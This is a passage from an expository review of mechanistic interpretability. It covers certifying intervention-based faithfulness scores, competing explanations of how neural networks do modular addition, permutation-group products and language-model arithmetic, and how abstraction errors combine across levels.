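An IIA measured on a sample of swaps also has a margin of error, which researchers often leave out. The formula that Yan and colleagues used for the accuracy of a neuron's label gives this margin when the number of candidates is set to one. For 1,000 randomly chosen swaps, the measured IIA is within 4.3 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability. This guarantee requires the researcher to choose the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will report inflated results more than 5% of the time.

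Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts methods that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points. A sharper version assigns each possible value of the true score an imaginary gambler, who bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. A researcher can reject any value whose gambler reaches that multiple. In Asiaee's experiments, the sharper version usually needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than the simplest one.

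Researchers can also run more trials on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results to correct for it. If a kind of swap makes up 1% of the intended test but 10% of the trials, each of those trials gets a tenth of the usual weight. This method helped more with finding failures than with certifying good explanations. In one case it raised the number of trials needed from 64 to 131.

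A certificate applies only to the swaps the researcher specified. Asiaee tested a network that recognises handwritten digits against a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, IIA was 99.0%, and 64 trials were enough to certify that it exceeded 90%. When the chance was 50%, IIA was 68.9% for the same network and the same simplified version.

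A certificate also doesn't single out one explanation. Asiaee tested GPT-2 small on choosing between two names, restoring the normal activations of selected attention heads during runs on altered prompts. Sets of 3 to 13 heads all recovered 96% to 97% of the normal behaviour, and all earned a certificate for more than 90%. Asiaee accepts that the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish that the score measures the right thing. The random Pythia models could also earn a certificate for their perfect IIA if the test used the same names as the training.

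## Rival explanations of networks that do arithmetic

Even if one algorithm scores highly as an explanation of a network, a different one might score just as well. For three arithmetic tasks, researchers have proposed more than one serious explanation of the same kind of network. Some of these explanations contradict each other, and others describe the same computation at different levels.

### Adding on a clock face

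Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with p = 59. In the two networks they studied most closely, training had arranged the embeddings (the activations that represent each input number) in circles, with the number a at the point

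E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k, the circle's frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30° from the next.

Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to use such a circle, now called the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles. On the ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network then gives each possible answer c a logit of

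Clock: Q(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre of the circle, at an angle of 15°. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is much further out, at 0.97, but also at 15°. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. (The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.) The logits are

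Pizza: Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the algorithm unreliable when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

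The two algorithms also need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(w(a + b)) equals cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb, and attention can multiply. Pizza only needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a few neurons can approximately double the midpoint's angle from 15° to 30°, the angle of the answer.

### The pattern that separates them

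In a network that uses Clock, the correct answer's logit should be the same for every pair of inputs, because cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1 whenever c is the correct answer. In one that uses Pizza, it should vary with a − b. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. The correct answer's logit varied strongly with a − b in the fixed-attention network but not in the ordinary one.

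Zhong and colleagues then restricted the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The Clock formula scored that high despite being wrong for this network because it shares a factor with the Pizza formula, so explaining most of the variance doesn't show that a formula is right. The Clock formula also described the ordinary network imperfectly. With one circle, that network's correct logits varied with a + b. Zhong and colleagues had not expected this and attributed it to an imperfect final step.

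Another test compares how the output responds to small changes in each embedding. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so making the same change to either one should have the same effect. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some appeared to be hybrids, perhaps with different algorithms on different circles. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings circular enough to count as either, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The two accounts therefore leave out most of the networks in the study, even if both are correct.

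### One template for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza both implement a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to replace a large modular sum with several smaller ones. Take 11 + 8 modulo 15. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the answer must be 4, 9 or 14. The answer is therefore 4, the only number on both lists.

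This doesn't work when p is 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. The approximate version replaces each list with a set of numbers close together on one of the circles. Each circle favours the correct answer and its neighbours. The neighbours differ between frequencies, so the correct answer is the only number that every circle strongly favours.

For example, with p = 11 and one circle of frequency 1, the correct answer gets a logit of 1 and the numbers next to it get 0.84, a gap of 0.16. A second circle, of frequency 3, also gives the correct answer 1 but gives those neighbors −0.14. Adding the two circles' logits gives the correct answer 2 and its closest competitor 0.70, a gap of 1.30.

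The template makes predictions that neither Clock nor Pizza makes. If frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of p, so making p ten times larger adds a roughly fixed number of frequencies. The researchers found this pattern in fixed-attention transformers, ordinary transformers and networks without attention. In networks without attention that had up to four layers, they could also replace every neuron's input with a fitted combination of waves and keep perfect accuracy. When p was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact remainders, as the theorem suggests.

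The template, however, omits the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Someone who knows only the template can predict that the correct answer will win and roughly how many circles the network needs, but not which pairs of inputs will produce the weakest correct logits, or that fixing the attention will change this pattern. The Pizza formula is more useful for finding inputs where a little noise would cause a mistake, because it identifies the nearly opposite pairs. The template also doesn't specify the number of neurons per frequency, which the paper lists as an open problem.

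The paper compares the template to breadth-first search, a graph-exploration method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, descriptions of the template and of the Pizza circuit can both be faithful to the same network. Clock and Pizza still compete as accounts of how that network implements the template. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on which differences an explanation is supposed to predict.

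But the paper also has evidence about the finer level. In every architecture, the total input to a typical first-layer neuron was the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. This is a problem for Clock, because attention should already have combined the two waves into a single wave in a + b.

### Whether the Clock exists at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, turned this observation into a geometric argument against Clock. They start with neurons whose total input, before the activation rule, is

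cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the shifts φ and ψ are fixed by training and can differ between neurons. If φ equals ψ in each neuron, all the neurons with a given frequency depend on just two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, multiplied by two, and over all inputs they fill a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle that Clock requires.

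To find out which case occurs in practice, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. In both ordinary and fixed-attention transformers, the strongest activations were usually at inputs where a and b were close, as expected if φ and ψ are nearly equal. The researchers also examined a group of neurons in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in that group, and the inputs formed the disc expected under the Pizza explanation. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

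The theorem alone can't establish this because its assumption already rules Clock out. A neuron in a Clock circuit would receive a wave in a + b, which doesn't have the assumed form. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements, which are strong but not uniform. The paper's appendix reports that a few neurons in ordinary transformers respond to a wave in a + b, and describes attention as a weak source of the multiplication that Clock needs.

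A result in the appendix is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the two transformers do the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the similarity of responses to small changes in the embeddings, using every combination of inputs and outputs, and still found what they call a very strong difference between ordinary and fixed-attention transformers. They attribute the difference to how easily each architecture can learn unequal shifts. They also infer that the transformers do not perform vector addition, because of the distance between both transformers and a simple network that adds the embeddings. Yet the main text describes the disc as the result of vector addition.

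The two teams may disagree partly because they examined different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues defined Pizza by the pattern in the logits, not by the particular circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons. A network could form the Pizza disc there and then reduce the dependence on a − b in later steps, so that its logits looked more like Clock's. The Clock formula would then describe the network's outputs fairly well, but the claim that its attention adds angles would be false.

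### Matrices and cosets

Another dispute concerns networks trained to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement y and then another rearrangement x has the same effect as a single rearrangement, called their product, x⋆y. With this product, the 120 rearrangements form a group named S5. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one layer of neurons, to take x and y and return x⋆y.

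Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that these networks multiply matrices. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a five-by-five table of 0s and 1s, and multiplying the tables for x and y gives the table for x⋆y. To test a candidate answer z, one can combine x⋆y with the reverse of z and add up the diagonal of the resulting table. The sum is the number of objects that return to their original places, which is 5 if z is correct and at most 3 otherwise. In their account, the networks use the same method with more compact matrices, called irreducible representations.

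In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined the same task and found cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the object in place 2 to place 4". The two signals entering a neuron depended only on which cosets contained x and y, and the signals cancelled when the product belonged to a particular set. When they didn't cancel, the neuron made answers outside that set more likely.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a more specific structure that includes both observations. It is easiest to follow with three objects. Suppose the network assigns the numbers 0, 1 and 3 to places 1, 2 and 3. For each pair of places, j and i, one neuron tests whether x⋆y moves an object from j to i:

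1. Find the place from which x would move an object to i, and take that place's number.
2. Find the place to which y moves the object in j, and subtract that place's number.
3. Apply ReLU to the difference, and subtract the result from the logit of every candidate that moves j to i.

If the two places are the same, the object goes from j to i, the difference is zero, and the neuron has no effect.

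For example, let y swap places 1 and 2, and let x swap places 2 and 3. One wrong candidate leaves every object where it is. For the object in place 2 to end up back there, x would have to take it from place 3, whose number is 3. But y moves that object to place 1, whose number is 0. The difference is 3, so this candidate loses 3. Its other two differences are −1 and −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The correct candidate has three differences of zero and loses nothing. Every wrong candidate loses something, because its differences add up to zero without all being zero, so at least one is positive.

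In this circuit, the signals entering each neuron come from the entries of a single matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and depend only on where a rearrangement moves one object, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's incoming signal has the form their circuit requires exactly when it has both properties. The two earlier teams had therefore described the neurons correctly, and their observations were compatible, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

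The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learned one representation of S5 much more often than another, although both use matrices of the same size. In the new circuit, the common representation needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted to compare the accounts more strictly than by checking whether each fitted some of the evidence. Following earlier work by Gross and colleagues, they converted explanations into compact proofs, which are short calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to show that it works without trying every input.

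A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and a description of the explanation. It then takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one.
3. Find a maximum for how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this gap.
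4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the margin is at least 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must give the right answer for that pair. If the difference could be 6, the network may still be right, but the verifier can't count that pair as correct. A false explanation therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy, because its idealised network is too different from the real one, but it can't make the guarantee false.

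The verifier is faster than checking every input directly because of a symmetry in the circuit. In the idealised network, the logit for z depends only on how z differs from the correct product, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 input pairs and can be found with a single run. Direct checking takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the cube of the number of rearrangements. The verifier reduces the cube to a square, although it still has to bound the difference between the idealised network and the original.

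Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Checking all the inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that every network was perfectly accurate. The verifier based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. A verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, and the researchers could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

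In some of the failures, the numbers assigned to places weren't the same for all the neurons that should have shared them. In others, neurons for some pairs of places were missing. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The descriptions of individual neurons in terms of matrix entries and cosets were both true of every network examined, but the proposed algorithm for the whole network held for only about half. This is good evidence of logical independence in trained networks, and it doesn't depend on an artificial mapping.

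The 0% bound for cosets is much weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks. Where the explanation left something unspecified, the verifier had to use worst-case assumptions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. No fixed procedure exists for translating an informal explanation into a verifier, so a poor bound can come from the translation. Wu and colleagues also accept that the coset account includes real observations and explains part of the networks' performance.

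Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by altering the networks' internal activations. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results that pointed in the same direction. In this case, then, passing an intervention test gave an explanation little support, although failing one could have counted strongly against it. The reverse was true of bounds, since a tight bound strongly supported an explanation but a poor one counted little against it.

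A bound on a network's accuracy gives evidence about its mechanism when the verifier uses the structure that the explanation describes to reach a nearly perfect bound with less computation than trying every input. A tight bound alone isn't enough, because accuracy concerns only outputs, and trying every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation.

### A bag of heuristics

Addition in large language models is harder to study because nobody trained these models specifically to add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two groups of researchers, one that finds algorithms in these models and one that finds collections of simpler rules.

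In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued for rules by studying neurons. They gave models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the correct answer kept 96% of its normal score, measured relative to the highest logit. In the middle and later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were needed.

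Many of these neurons activated in patterns that a person could describe. One was active when a subtraction problem had an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular final digits or to two equal inputs. The researchers called each such pattern a heuristic and wrote a program that assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that activated the neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those that fit the heuristic. The program classified 91% of the important neurons.

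Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the neurons' effects matched these labels. Accuracy was 95% before any ablation. Ablating all the neurons for one heuristic lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that heuristic covered, and by less on other problems. Ablating neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem had a much larger effect. They concluded that a model has no single coherent algorithm and answers correctly because many unrelated rules each add a little to the right answer's logit.

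The 91% is the share of neurons with a recognisable pattern and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour those patterns explain. The 96% comes from a circuit that still contains the neurons' real activations, so it measures how well the researchers located the computation. Neither figure measures how accurately a model would add if each neuron did only what its label describes. The labels also predicted mistakes poorly. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, although the neurons' combined contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower.

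### A helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They found that the activations for a number a are well described by nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first value increases steadily and the others go around four circles. A circle combined with a steady increase makes a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix. The values on the T = 10 circle go around once every ten numbers, so they give the final digit. The T = 2 circle separates odd from even, and the T = 100 circle gives the approximate size.

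Researchers tested the helix by running GPT-J on an addition problem and replacing the activations for the first number with those for a different number. Using the real activations raised the logit of the new answer by up to 8.34. Using the values that the helix predicts raised it by up to 7.21, more than the 6.13 from a standard summary with the same number of dimensions. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers.

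Their proposed algorithm is a version of Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. For 37 + 45, the T = 10 circle would combine 7 and 5 to give a final digit of 2, and the T = 100 circle would place the sum near 82.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a formula that combines linear terms with waves in a, b and a + b. The model performed about 75% as well as it did with the neurons' real inputs. This is closer to the test that the heuristics account lacks, because it runs the model on values from the explanation itself. But they could not find how the MLPs turn two helices into one, the step that would make the algorithm Clock rather than Pizza or something else.

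| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Most detailed analysis | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
| Problems | Four operations with one-token numbers | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| What they describe | When neurons are active and which answers they promote | The values that represent a, b and a + b |
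| Main result | Circuit keeps 96% of the normalised score | Formulas for neuron inputs give about 75% of performance |
| Main gap | How the rules work together | How the helix for a + b is built |

The two studies share two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Their most detailed evidence comes from different models, and the percentages measure different things, so 96% against 75% does not show that heuristics are the better explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix for a + b had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suggest that Llama's different MLP design may be the reason, and that Clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once.

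### When a heuristic is a point on a circle

A neuron that reads the helix can look exactly like a heuristic. Suppose one neuron measures how close the sum is to 82 on the T = 100 circle and is active only when the cosine is above 0.8. For sums below 100, it is active from 72 to 92, so a researcher would reasonably label it "answers between 72 and 92". Another neuron might measure how close the sum is to 2 on the T = 10 circle, with a cutoff of 0.9. It would be labeled "answers ending in 2" because it is active only for those sums. Both labels would be correct even though the neurons use the helix.

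The two descriptions differ on other inputs. The first neuron is also active for sums from 172 to 192, because the circle repeats every hundred numbers, while a true range rule would not repeat. A neuron that also used the helix's steady increase could avoid this repetition. Whether the descriptions agree about a neuron can therefore depend on which sums the researcher tries.

The two explanations conflict more seriously over how the computation is organised. The helix account requires an intermediate representation of the sum, which some layers build and later layers read, whereas unrelated rules that each promote an answer would not need one. The evidence for the helix account is fairly strong in GPT-J, where replacing the last token's activations with fitted helix values has much of the same effect as using the real activations. This counts against the claim that there is no algorithm,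 but not against the descriptions of individual neurons, since many neurons with simple patterns could build the helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as real but only part of a larger mechanism.

### Later tests on the same neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came close to a joint test by studying neurons and circles together in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle of twelve and might have been expected to move six steps around it.

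The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns where a variable is represented, and found that the model combined the inputs in layer 18. When they copied the result from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The model gave the copied sum, as predicted, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Those answers would be expected if the copied activations specified a position on the circles but not the hundreds digit.

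Much of that layer's contribution to addition came from only 28 neurons. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept these neurons and zeroed all the others in the layer's MLP, accuracy was 86%, and most of the errors came from problems with two large numbers. The neurons formed groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity repeated with its group's period as the sum increased, and its output pointed along the circle with the same period.

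One of the neurons with period 2 is active when the model adds an even and an odd number, which gives an odd sum. This neuron can be described as a heuristic about odd and even numbers, and it also contributes to the T = 2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed it and its partner for even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Within each group, the neurons' outputs added up to a vector pointing to the sum's position on the circle. So in this layer, neurons with simple patterns together represent the sum, and both descriptions are accurate.

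The experiment also suggests how the model might build the new circle. Neurons in Llama's MLPs multiply two signals, which is the operation Clock requires. For the questions about months, days and hours, each signal carried a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. For ordinary addition, however, both signals mixed both inputs in every neuron, so this doesn't yet show that the model adds angles.

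Feucht and colleagues don't take a position on the dispute, and their results don't settle it for the models that both earlier teams studied. They concentrate on one layer of one model, while Nikankin and colleagues examined 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues also had to make their changes ten times as large as normal to change the model's answers by altering the circles directly. They take this as a sign that these features may not fully control what later layers do.

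In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) strengthened the case that heuristic neurons matter. In three Llama 3 models, they found a small set of neurons that contributed to arithmetic whether the problem was written in symbols, words or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. But the successful run used the same numbers, so the copied activations could already carry the right answer. The result shows that the neurons convey the answer in every format, which would be true whether they follow separate rules or read a helix.

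*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites the heuristics and helix papers together as evidence that language models represent numbers on several circles. It treats the shared addition circuit as a reason to trust Llama 3.1 8B on new problems, as long as the circuit still controls the output. That condition matters because the model answered only 82% of the questions about months correctly, even when the interval was no longer than a year. For longer intervals, it often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

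The circles are also weaker evidence of an algorithm than they may appear, because two models could both have circles for numbers and still add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic number representations throughout the language models it studied. But in models trained from scratch to add numbers that fit in a single token, it found that several strategies worked and that the representations depended on the training method.

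## How faithfulness and error pass between levels

In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons with simple patterns add up to positions on circles, so two faithful descriptions at different levels fit together. Explanations can fit together without one implying the other. An exact explanation at one level sometimes does imply one at another level, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook. Most real explanations are approximate, so it also matters how their errors accumulate.

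### What an exact explanation fixes

| If this is exact | It fixes | Provided that | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm and its mapping | Outputs on the inputs it covers, and attributions computed only from those outputs | The mapping keeps the whole output, not just the top answer | Attributions that use other inputs, and the roles of single neurons |
| Every weight and activation rule | All outputs, attributions and effects of interventions | No part is missing | Which of several matching algorithms to give |
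| A wiring diagram without weights | Which inputs cannot affect the output | No connection is missing | How much the other inputs matter, and how they combine |
| A non-zero Shapley value | That some path leads from the input to the output | The score comes from real changes in the output | Which path it is, and what happens along it |

The first row holds because doing nothing counts as an intervention. If the algorithm matches the network under every intervention it covers, it also gives the same output as the network when nobody intervenes. Calculating Shapley values for adder A with a baseline of zeros requires only the outputs for inputs with some digits replaced by 0. Those are all ordinary inputs, so anyone who knows the algorithm can calculate the scores without the network.

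Integrated Gradients also depends on the network's behavior at inputs between the digits, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4.5. Suppose neuron 1 of adder A computed x + y + sin(πx) × sin(πy). The extra term is zero when x and y are whole numbers, so the neuron still holds the partial sum for every pair of digits and every swap still passes. But on the input 1, 2, 4, 9, the Integrated Gradients scores change from 1, 2, 4 and 0 to about 2.33, 0.67, 4 and 0. The algorithm is equally exact for both versions of the network, so it can't determine the scores.

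It doesn't determine what each neuron does either. We could replace neuron 1 with two neurons, one holding x + w and the other holding y + 9 − w, and have the output add both and subtract 9. The mapping would then define the partial sum as their total minus 9. The algorithm still passes every swap of the pair, because w cancels out. But the first neuron in the pair responds to w, the fourth digit, and setting that neuron to zero lowers the output by x + w.

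A complete account of the weights determines what every neuron does and whether a given algorithm matches the network under a given mapping. But several algorithms can match, as with the network that doubles x and then adds 2, so even a complete account doesn't select one. A label for every neuron would determine much less, because labels such as "years" don't give the strength of the connections.

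The converse of the last row doesn't hold. Without a path from an input to the output, changing the input can't change the output, so a non-zero Shapley value proves that a path exists. A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that there is no path, because effects along different paths can cancel.

### Explaining a network in stages

Researchers often simplify a network in stages, for example from the whole network to a circuit and from the circuit to an algorithm. If both stages are exact, so is the combination. Let L be the network, M the middle model and H the simplest one. With the maps τ and ω from causal abstraction, which translate values and interventions, the two stages give

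τ₂(τ₁(Run(L, i))) = τ₂(Run(M, ω₁(i))) = Run(H, ω₂(ω₁(i)))

The first equality holds because M abstracts L, and the second because H abstracts M. The second abstraction must cover every intervention on M that the first one produces.

For example, "add the first two digits, then add the third" is an exact abstraction of adder A. A coarser algorithm that tracks only whether each number is odd or even is an exact abstraction of the first algorithm, so it must also be an exact abstraction of adder A. If a swap sets the partial sum to 8 while the third digit is 4, the coarser algorithm predicts an even output, and the network returns 12.

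However, a coarse explanation can be faithful even if the finer explanation it came from is not. Suppose the middle algorithm gives a total that is always 2 too high. The odd-or-even algorithm above it is still right about the network. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves more generally that adding a stage can reduce the error.

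Coarse explanations can also be exact because they contain little information. Zennaro and colleagues compare two simplifications of a model of smoking and lung cancer. One keeps two variables and has an error of about 0.385. The other keeps a single variable and has an error of zero because it contains no causal relationships. They therefore propose a second measure that also counts lost information, by translating the simple model's predictions back into the detailed model's variables. For any given intervention, this measure is never smaller than the ordinary error.

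### How errors add up

The combined error of two stages is no larger than the sum of their separate errors under some ways of measuring error, but not others. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a temperature on the same scale. Temperatures above 1 are fairly common when both air conditioners are set to 100, less common when only the first one is, and rare when the first has any other setting. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further simplification removes the influence of the first.

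They then set both air conditioners to 100 and compare the predicted temperatures. They measure error by KL divergence, the usual score for circuits. The first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, which add up to 0.61, but the combined error is 1.52. The original model gives a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, whereas the simplest model almost never does.

This happens because KL divergence depends on the ratios between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probability for each outcome. Suppose three models assign an event probabilities of 10%, 1% and one in ten billion. The divergence between the first and second is 0.14. The divergence between the second and third is only 0.17, because the enormous ratio between their probabilities for the event has a weight of just 1%. Between the first and third, that weight is 10%, so the divergence is 1.98.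 Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined divergence can be as large as you like even when the divergence at each step is as small as you like.

They use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. If someone flips a fair coin to choose one of two models, draws an outcome from that model, and shows you only the outcome, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives you about the coin. It is 0 if the models make identical predictions and 1 if their predictions never overlap. For the air conditioners, the two simplifications have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, within the limit of 0.42.

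The limit holds in general for two reasons. First, the distance from one distribution to another is never greater than the total distance through a third. Second, applying the same step to two distributions never increases the distance between them, so the second stage can't magnify the error from the first. Rischel and Weichwald define a simplification's error as its largest error under any intervention, so the limit covers all the interventions in their model.

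Researchers who study neural networks usually report an average instead. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for average errors. It measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outcomes. For deterministic models, this distance is 1 when the outputs disagree and 0 when they agree, so the average error is the share of interventions that fail. If 95% of interventions pass at the first stage and 90% at the second, at least 85% pass overall.

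But this requires the two stages to be tested on matching interventions. Suppose the middle model allows a common kind of intervention and a rare kind, and the first stage passes on every common one and fails on every rare one. If 99% of the interventions in the test are common, the measured error is 1%. Now suppose the second stage is exact, but every intervention on the simplest model corresponds to a rare one on the middle model. The combined error is then 100%, although the measured errors add up to 1%.

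Drawing interventions uniformly at every level satisfies the assumption if each higher-level value corresponds to the same number of lower-level values. Even simple addition doesn't meet this condition. If one level has pairs of digits and the next has their sums, ten pairs add up to 9 but only one adds up to 0. A researcher who draws uniformly at both levels then tests a different mix of cases at each, and can't simply add the errors.

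Méloux and colleagues also show that part of the result holds for KL divergence. If the ratio between the relevant probabilities stays within a fixed limit, the combined error is at most the sum of the two stages' errors plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the second stage's error. The example with a probability of one in ten billion shows how large that limit may need to be.

### Every link passes but the chain fails

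Exactness passes from one stage of simplification to the next, but not along a chain of causes within a single explanation. Zennaro and colleagues prove the second point with a model in which X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X also affects Z directly. An explanation that leaves out the direct effect can be exactly right about how X affects Y and how Y affects Z, yet wrong about how X affects Z.

Suppose X is a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1, Y copies X, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ. In the explanation, Y also copies X, but Z is a coin flip that does not depend on Y.

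| Intervention | Variable compared | In the model | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | Y | Copies X | Copies X |
| Set Y | Z | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Set X | Z | Always 0 | 0 or 1, equally often |

The second test passes because setting Y leaves X random, and a random X makes Z look random. When someone sets only X, Y copies it, so X and Y never differ. Someone who tested each connection of a circuit separately and compared only the overall distribution of results could make the same mistake. Comparing results one input at a time would reveal the problem, because Z would then depend on X in a regular way.

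Tests of single variables can also miss what happens when two variables change together. Let X be a coin flip again, let V and W both copy it, and let Y be 1 if V and W differ. Setting only V or only W makes Y a coin flip, so an explanation in which Y is always a coin flip passes both tests. It fails when someone sets V and W at once, because their values then determine Y. This is why Zennaro and colleagues can't reduce a test of several simultaneous interventions to separate tests of each one.

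In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a stricter relation between models. The two models must give matching results under intervention, and each mechanism in the simple model must also match a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

An explanation can also be wrong because of parts of the network that it doesn't mention. In one test case that Méloux and colleagues built, X determines M, M determines Y, and two other parts, a and b, are supposed to do nothing. In the faulty version, Y is also 1 whenever a and b differ, which happens only if someone changes them. No test limited to X, M and Y can find this backup route.

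Méloux and colleagues therefore include random changes to the unmapped parts in their error measure, which detected the fault in all six of their test cases. Without those changes, the measure missed the backup route and another case with a hidden cause. IIA, which compares only final outputs, detected two of the six faults. It missed, for example, an explanation that had an intermediate value of 3x where the system had 2x, and compensated for the difference in a later step.

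### Testing steps separately and in sequence

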